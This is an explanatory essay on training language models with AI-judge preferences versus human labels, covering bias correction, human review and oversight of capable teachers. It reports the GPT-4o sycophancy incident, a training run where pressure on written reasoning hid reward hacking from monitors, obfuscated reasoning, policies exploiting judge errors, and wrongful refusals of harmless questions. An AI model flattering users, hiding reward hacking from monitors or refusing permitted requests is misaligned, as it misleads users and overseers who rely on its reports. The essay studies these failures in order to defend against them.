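| Checkpoint | Judge's win rate | Judge's overestimate in the human sample | Corrected win rate | Win rate if the first correction is reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 3 points | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 64% | 6 points | 58% | 61% |
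| 3 | 69% | 14 points | 55% | 66% |

The human win rate peaks at the second checkpoint, but reusing the first correction makes the policy appear to improve throughout. People therefore have to judge a new random sample at each checkpoint.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves a related result for ranking models. If the chance of asking a person shrinks towards zero, estimates of win rates can't keep improving at the usual rate. A good judge reduces how often people need to be asked, but only a perfect one would remove the need. Because the method estimates how people would vote, it reproduces any mistakes in their votes.

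### The GPT-4o rollback

Human evaluation can also fail if evaluators judge the same quality that training already rewards. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later because the model had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update made several changes, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

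The evidence before launch was mixed:

| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, including tests of behaviour | Generally looked good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy before release | None existed |

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call". The testers had not identified the problem precisely. Their testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style.

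The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because OpenAI's A/B tests also rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward agreement in the moment, the same preference raises both the training reward and the test result, even though the test judgments were held out from training. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A better check would have included people with more time, or people judging conversations they weren't part of.

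OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow concerns about behaviour to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. This policy gives a few careful testers more influence than the average of many votes. It will sometimes delay a good model, but a vague warning from experienced testers can at least justify a closer look.

### The goblins

The second incident was harmless, but it shows how a small preference can spread. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. The company checked those words because a safety researcher had noticed a few uses of them and asked to include them in a review of verbal tics.

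The rise did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when mentions of creatures became even more common. They were concentrated in an optional personality called Nerdy, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI then compared answers that contained creature words with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

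OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy prompt. Later training could reinforce this, because some of the model's own answers became examples for fine-tuning. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it showed the same habit although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI removed the reward, filtered the training data and added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction also covered raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

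Human win rates probably would not have revealed the growing use of "goblin" early, since one goblin in an answer does little harm and may even be charming. Comparing the frequency of every word between checkpoints could have shown "goblin" among the largest changes, even if nobody had suspected it. Developers should run that comparison on ordinary prompts as well as on those where a reward applies, because a reward's effects can spread to other prompts.

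### Keep the detector out of the reward

If developers penalise the policy whenever a signal detects bad behaviour, the policy can learn to avoid the signal without giving up the behaviour.

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and people or other models can read it for signs of reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, that had put pressure on this written reasoning.

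| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought hacking had fallen by more than half. If the number of hacks rose in line with the 26% figure, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the start. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably made the model mention hacking less, though two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

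A reward can also make written reasoning hard to read without targeting it. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes a model that must track coin flips while a penalty discourages long reasoning. The model starts using abbreviations that obscure what it is working out. The paper's framework predicts that rewards cause this problem when they conflict with the reasoning the task requires, and that other rewards leave the reasoning readable.

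The same applies to the rest of the monitoring procedure. If developers add the second judge's scores to the reward, the policy will start to exploit that judge's errors, and the scores will become a less reliable check. The held-out human votes also stop being an independent check if developers train on them. Even using one set of votes to choose the best of many checkpoints makes that set less independent, which is another reason to confirm the choice on new prompts.

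Developers can act on what a detector finds. OpenAI traced the goblins to a faulty reward and removed that reward. Developers can also use some of the human judgments as training labels, as long as they collect new judgments on different prompts for the next check.

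## When is a teacher's preference an acceptable target?

Monitoring can show that a training run has gone wrong, but developers have to decide before it starts whether the teacher's preferences are worth training on. Six conditions bear on that decision.

| Condition | Evidence that it holds | Case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's errors are mostly noise | On pairs that people have judged carefully, its mistakes don't favour any property, for any type of prompt | It favours long answers to requests for advice and short answers about code, so its length bias averages zero |
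| Developers know its bias and can correct it | A correction fitted to some human labels also works on new ones | The people who supply those labels share the bias, such as trust in a confident tone |
| Facts or outcomes can check the answers | Wrong answers planted among right ones fail the check | A summary is accurate but omits the one clause the reader needed |
| The policy stays close to the data on which people validated the teacher | People still agree with the teacher about the policy's latest answers | A teacher validated on summaries of Reddit posts starts grading summaries of contracts |
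| The people affected endorse its principles | They still accept the principles after seeing the answers that result | People endorse "be supportive", and the teacher rewards answers that never correct anyone |
| A human check can overrule it | Reviewers catch planted bad labels, and their rejections change the training data | Reviewers see the teacher's verdict first and approve nearly everything |

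A teacher doesn't have to meet all six. Something has to limit the damage from its errors, but that could be averaging, a correction or an outside check. Endorsement matters most where the answer depends on values. Human review and fresh votes matter for every task, because training keeps producing answers that nobody has compared before.

### Random errors and correctable bias

Random errors are the easiest to tolerate. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of HH-RLHF pairs, then trained reward models on the result. The average score gap between the two answers halved when about 16% of the labels were corrupted for a small model and 33% for a larger one. But the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half the labels were wrong, at which point the labels carry no information about quality. Even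 a teacher with purely random errors could therefore push a policy towards longer answers.

Errors also tend to cluster on certain prompts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that labellers disagree more when prompts are complex or ambiguous, so developers need to test for bias on those prompts separately. Even a slight bias can have a large effect on the trained model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which is about human raters, considers a shift in preference from 50% to 53%. Under Lee and colleagues' training objective, the best possible policy would turn that shift into odds of nearly ten to one. Developers can look for such biases by estimating how each label affects a reward model's performance, a method that *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) found can reveal complex labeller biases.

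Once developers know about a bias, a few human labels can help to correct it. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, take pairs that have both kinds of label and measure how differently the human and teacher labels would change the model. They then add part of that difference to what the model learns from the teacher. With unlimited teacher labels, the best share to add is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

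Here B is how far the teacher's labels push the model in the wrong direction, n is the number of human labels in each training step, and S is the variation in the human signal that the teacher's labels can't predict. If B² is 0.01 and S is 1, the best share of the correction to apply is 0.5 with 100 human labels and 0.9 with 900. Applying the full correction would remove the bias, but with few human labels it would add too much noise.

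The researchers tested this on about 78,000 preference pairs. For 5% of the pairs, they used the dataset's own labels as the human labels. The table shows how often the resulting reward models predicted held-out preferences.

| Teacher's agreement with the dataset's labels | Human labels only | Both kinds pooled, uncorrected | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 78% |
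| 66% | 66% | 64% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 71% |

Pooling the labels without a correction helped when the teacher was good and hurt when it was mediocre. The last row is odd because a teacher that agrees with people half the time provides no information about their preferences. Its five-point gain over human labels must come from something else, such as luck or steadier training. Some of the gain in the other rows may have the same source.

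### Sending the hard pairs to people

Another way to combine the two sources is to have people label only the pairs that the teacher is likely to get wrong. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2024) learns which pairs to route to people and which to a model. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, choose the pairs using a reward model:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and the researchers fit a reward model to its labels.
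2. They rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. A label that conflicts with the general pattern ends up near the bottom.
3. People relabel pairs from the low end of the ranking. The method reverses the labels at the very bottom automatically, because they contradict the pattern so strongly.
4. A new reward model learns from the human labels, which count several times over, and from the teacher labels that fit the pattern best. The cycle then repeats.

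The final reward model labels the whole dataset, and DPO then trains a policy on those labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compares the trained policies with their starting models.

| Labels | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Teacher, plus people on a random 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Teacher, plus people on a targeted 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

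At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, human labels for 100,000 pairs would cost $130,000. Labelling them all with a model and having people label 6% would cost about $9,000 to $10,000, plus the computing cost of repeated training.

Savings may be smaller with ordinary crowd votes, because the labels Xu and colleagues used were probably much more consistent than usual. The dialogue reward model predicted 89.6% of held-out human preferences, while two people labelling HH-RLHF pairs in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study agreed only 59% of the time. That study allowed ties, which can lower agreement.

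The method can also miss a consistent bias in the teacher's preferences, because it looks for labels that conflict with the teacher's general pattern, and a consistent bias is part of that pattern. If the teacher nearly always prefers the longer answer, those labels will look reliable and people will rarely see them. Xu and colleagues do have people check some of the most confident labels, but the checked labels make up less than 0.1% of the data.

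Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, route pairs according to whose preferences the teacher predicts badly. If the teacher gives answer A a probability of p and three other models give it an average of m, the estimated error is

m(1 − p)² + (1 − m)p²

With p at 0.9, this is 0.09 if the other models also average 0.9, and 0.49 if they average 0.4. The second pair would be a much higher priority for the human budget. The method can also give extra weight to people whom the teacher represents poorly, or to a group the developer chooses.

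With human labels for 20% of pairs, the trained policies recovered 75% to 86% of the gap between using only teacher labels and using only true ones. When the pairs were chosen because the teacher was least sure about them, the policies recovered 40% to 49%. Most of the "people" were synthetic personas. In a test with 13 human raters, the targeted policy ranked about the same on average as the one trained on fully labelled data, but came first less often (27% compared with 38%).

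Doubling one group's weight raised the accuracy of its labels by nine to ten points, but used more than a third of the budget on about a tenth of the people. That left less for others, including some whom the teacher already represented badly.

How much to spend on human checking depends on the teacher's error rate. *ACT as Human* (2025) recommends having people check a share of items equal to that rate, plus a buffer of about 10% because the method for finding errors will miss some.

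### Why unanimity doesn't remove a shared bias

Developers can also avoid human labels by keeping only the pairs on which several models agree. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (Ryu, Jo and colleagues, 2026) did this for grammar correction. GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 compared corrections of the same sentence, and the researchers kept only the unanimous verdicts. Four people then judged 50 pairs on which the models had agreed and 50 on which they had split. Where at least three of the four people agreed, the models' verdict matched theirs on 24 of 31 unanimous pairs (77.4%) and 11 of 19 split pairs (57.9%).

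With so few pairs, a gap that large could easily arise by chance. The study's significant result (p = 0.027) is that people themselves agreed more often on the unanimous pairs, 62% compared with 38%. Filtering therefore seems to select easier pairs, and it may also discard pairs on which people's tastes differ.

Requiring unanimity works well only if the judge models make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right on 80% of pairs. If their errors are independent, 98.5% of their unanimous verdicts are right. But if half of each judge's errors come from the same 10% of pairs, in which all three prefer a longer but worse answer, and the rest are independent, only about 86% are right.

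| | All pairs, one judge | Unanimous pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 80% | 86.2% |
| Errors from the shared bias | 10% | 13.6% |
| Other errors | 10% | 0.2% |

The filter improves accuracy by removing almost all of the random errors, which training can tolerate, but it makes the shared bias more common. A fourth judge with the same bias would not help.

In the grammar study, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched people on 68.5% of pairs when judging whether a correction kept the original meaning, while the other two judges matched them on 39.5% and 47.0%. Unanimous verdicts matched people on only 56.1%, because requiring agreement threw out many pairs that Claude Haiku 4.5 had got right and the others had got wrong.

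Stronger judges may share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs from RewardBench, a test for reward models, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three therefore provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Five weaker open models were each given two prompts to make ten judges, whose errors had a correlation of 0.21, and these provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Using models from different companies didn't help much, since frontier models shared errors about equally within and across companies.

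*CARE* (2026) tries to separate an answer's quality from shared influences such as verbosity when combining the judges' scores. *JABER* (2026) treats agreement among judges as a sign of either a correct label or a shared bias, and updates the odds of each as new judgments arrive. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted labels, about 100 in their tests, though people's biases could distort those labels.

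*CropReward* (2026), a dataset of preferences between cropped photographs, uses unanimity among models more safely. Five models vote on each pair, and their votes determine how many people judge it. Unanimous pairs go to two people and the most divided pairs go to six. The annotators don't see the models' votes, and every final label comes from people. This takes up to two thirds less work than sending every pair to six people, and people can still overturn a mistake that all five models make.

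### Verdicts on four tasks

Whether a teacher's preference is an acceptable target depends on the task and on whether the teacher predicts people's votes, applies their principles or sets the standard itself.

| Task | Predictor | Delegate | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a document | Yes, with a correction for length | Yes, if readers say what the summary is for | No |
| Refusing dangerous requests | No, because quick votes can reward evasion | Yes, with public principles and human review | No |
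| Advising on a family quarrel | Not of immediate votes, possibly of later ones | Cautiously, if the principles also protect the absent relative | No |
| Judging a proof or program that few can assess | Only of experts' grades | Yes, if a reference, tests or a proof checker can support the verdict | No |

**Summarising** is the safest of the four. Anyone with the document can check a summary for invented facts, and people rated Lee and colleagues' two policies about equally. But a single teacher's preference can't settle what to include, because that depends on the reader. A tenant and a landlord might want different summaries of the same lease.

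**Refusals** affect people who never see the conversation, so the user's preference can't be the standard. Random labeling errors are less worrying here than errors that judges share. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's safety score stayed between 0.74 and 0.90 at every level of label noise except completely random labels. But on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety preferences, the three frontier models that Hossain and colleagues used as judges averaged 71% accuracy, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time. Choosing the better of two answers is different from deciding whether to refuse, but these figures don't support leaving that decision to a panel of models. A delegate might refuse to say which cleaning products are dangerous to mix because the answer mentions a toxic gas, so reviewers need to see wrongful refusals as well as harmful answers.

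**Advice on a family quarrel** is a task where predicting votes accurately can make the policy worse. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated validating advice highly even though it made them less willing to repair the relationship. The sycophantic model was also less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

The effects of sycophancy may last. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week study with 1,364 participants. Compared with people who used a neutral AI, those who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic one came 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to wanting its advice as much as advice from friends and family. Feeling understood explained much of this difference, but greater certainty did not.

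Users' ratings of the advice weeks later would be a better target. Those ratings would still leave out the relative, who is affected by the advice but doesn't rate it. A delegate could apply a principle such as "consider how the other person would describe the argument", but families differ over duty and forgiveness, so developers would need to test the principle with people from different backgrounds.

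**Proofs and programs** seem ideal for a teacher to judge because their correctness doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Even cheap models grade proofs well when given a reference solution. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave models an Olympiad problem, a correct proof and a candidate proof. GPT-OSS-120B matched human pass-or-fail decisions on 87.5% of 200 proofs for $0.32, and Claude Opus 4.7 matched 85.5% for $32.45, compared with the 71.5% that a grader would have matched by failing every proof.

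On the full set of 1,000, requiring all three cheap models to agree, instead of taking a majority vote, raised the share of proofs passed by the models that people had also passed from 74% to 86%. But it lowered the share of good proofs that the models passed from 91% to 78%.

Without a reference, models rate weak answers too highly. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader with no reference or marking scheme overrated weak proofs by an average of 1.7 points out of 7. In 80% of its 20 largest disagreements with a grader that had both, the proof was polished but contained basic logical errors. One judge in *QEDBENCH* (2026) approved nearly three quarters of flawed university-level proofs. A policy trained on such grades could learn to write polished proofs that are wrong.

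Good agreement on average scores can hide this problem, which matters because training depends on individual grades. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader's average scores for 14 models correlated at 0.93 and 0.96 with experts' scores, but the paper still recommends human checks on individual grades.

Disagreement with human graders doesn't always mean the model is wrong. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) found that teaching assistants agreed with each other on 87% to 95% of grades, but with a model on only 63% to 82%. The model had often found a real mistake and penalised it more harshly than the assistants did. In *GTBench* (2026), a model judge agreed with graph theory experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

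A proof assistant such as Lean can remove the need for a preference by checking every step of a proof. People then only have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem they meant. Programs are harder to check, because tests cover only the cases someone thought of.

### The case for the teacher and the case for people

Consistency is one argument for teacher labels. In AlpacaFarm, for example, GPT-4's labels varied much less than people's. But consistency also makes a teacher's biases easier to learn, whereas people's inconsistency averages out to some extent.

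Cost is a stronger argument, because one human label costs about as much as a hundred model labels. But a biased label isn't worth having just because it is cheap, as *ABC-Align* showed with its pooled labels. The savings are best spent on careful human judgments of the pairs where the teacher is weakest, and of a random sample that includes pairs where it seems reliable.

Supporters of human preferences can argue that people have authority over how an assistant treats them. Supporters of teacher preferences could reply that people can exercise this authority by choosing principles and reviewing results, without labelling every pair. That reply is convincing only if the review can lead to changes. Approval alone is not enough. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers must audit human approval against independent measures of oversight quality.

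People also disagree in ways that a single teacher can't represent. Developers often lose those differences too when they pool crowd labels. A teacher could in principle imitate many different users, but Ding and colleagues' experiments suggest that it would imitate some much better than others, which is a reason to collect human labels from the users it imitates least well.

Independence is the hardest advantage of human labellers to replace. They don't share the policy's training data or weights, so they are more likely to notice faults that the policy and its teacher have in common. People can be fooled too, but developers can keep their judgments independent by hiding the teacher's verdict from them. There is no similarly simple way to make the grader independent when the policy grades itself.

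The arguments from consistency and cost favour using a teacher to produce most of the labels, while those from authority, plurality and independence favour having people set the standard and check the results.

### Teachers more capable than their overseers

The best argument for following a teacher is that it may be able to judge work that people can't. Training a policy only on answers that people can assess would limit it where it could be most useful. But when people can't judge the work, their votes don't show whether the teacher is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human approval doesn't indicate correctness on tasks that are hard to supervise and have no clear-cut answer. Disagreement with people is also weak evidence against the teacher, because the people may be wrong.

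Other evidence can still show that a teacher has diverged from the truth or from its instructions:

- **Planted errors.** Experts insert a subtle mistake into a valid proof and see whether the teacher finds it.
- **Contradictions.** The teacher accepts both a claim and its opposite, or changes its verdict when someone rewrites the same argument in a more confident style.
- **Outcomes.** A program that it approved fails in use, or a prediction that it endorsed turns out to be false.
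- **Partial checks.** Several experts each assess the part of the task that they understand.

Partial checks can be used to estimate a teacher's overall accuracy even when nobody knows the full answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) derives an unbiased estimate from labels that only rule out a wrong answer. Suppose each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong options at random. When the teacher answers incorrectly, it will have picked the ruled-out option one time in three. If the teacher picks the ruled-out option on 10% of questions, its error rate is therefore about 30%.

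Researchers have proposed having models debate each other or help people evaluate other models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that these methods may fail because nobody has a good way to combine evidence from sources with correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues' results make that a practical concern. A person helped by a model doesn't always judge better than the person or the model would alone, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the benefits depend heavily on the task. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier developer using such oversight protocols in production.

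All of these tests can show that a teacher is bad more reliably than they can show that it is good. If a teacher catches all of 300 planted errors, its miss rate for errors of that kind is probably below 1%. But the result doesn't cover errors that no expert would think to plant, and a policy trained against the teacher will tend to make those.

A teacher's greater ability also counts for less on questions of values. A teacher that surpasses every mathematician may predict better than a family how quarrels usually end, and its predictions deserve weight if they keep coming true. But it can't prove that a person ought to value loyalty over honesty. If people understand the reasons for its advice and the likely consequences, and still reject the advice, that is evidence that the teacher has diverged from what they want, however capable it is.
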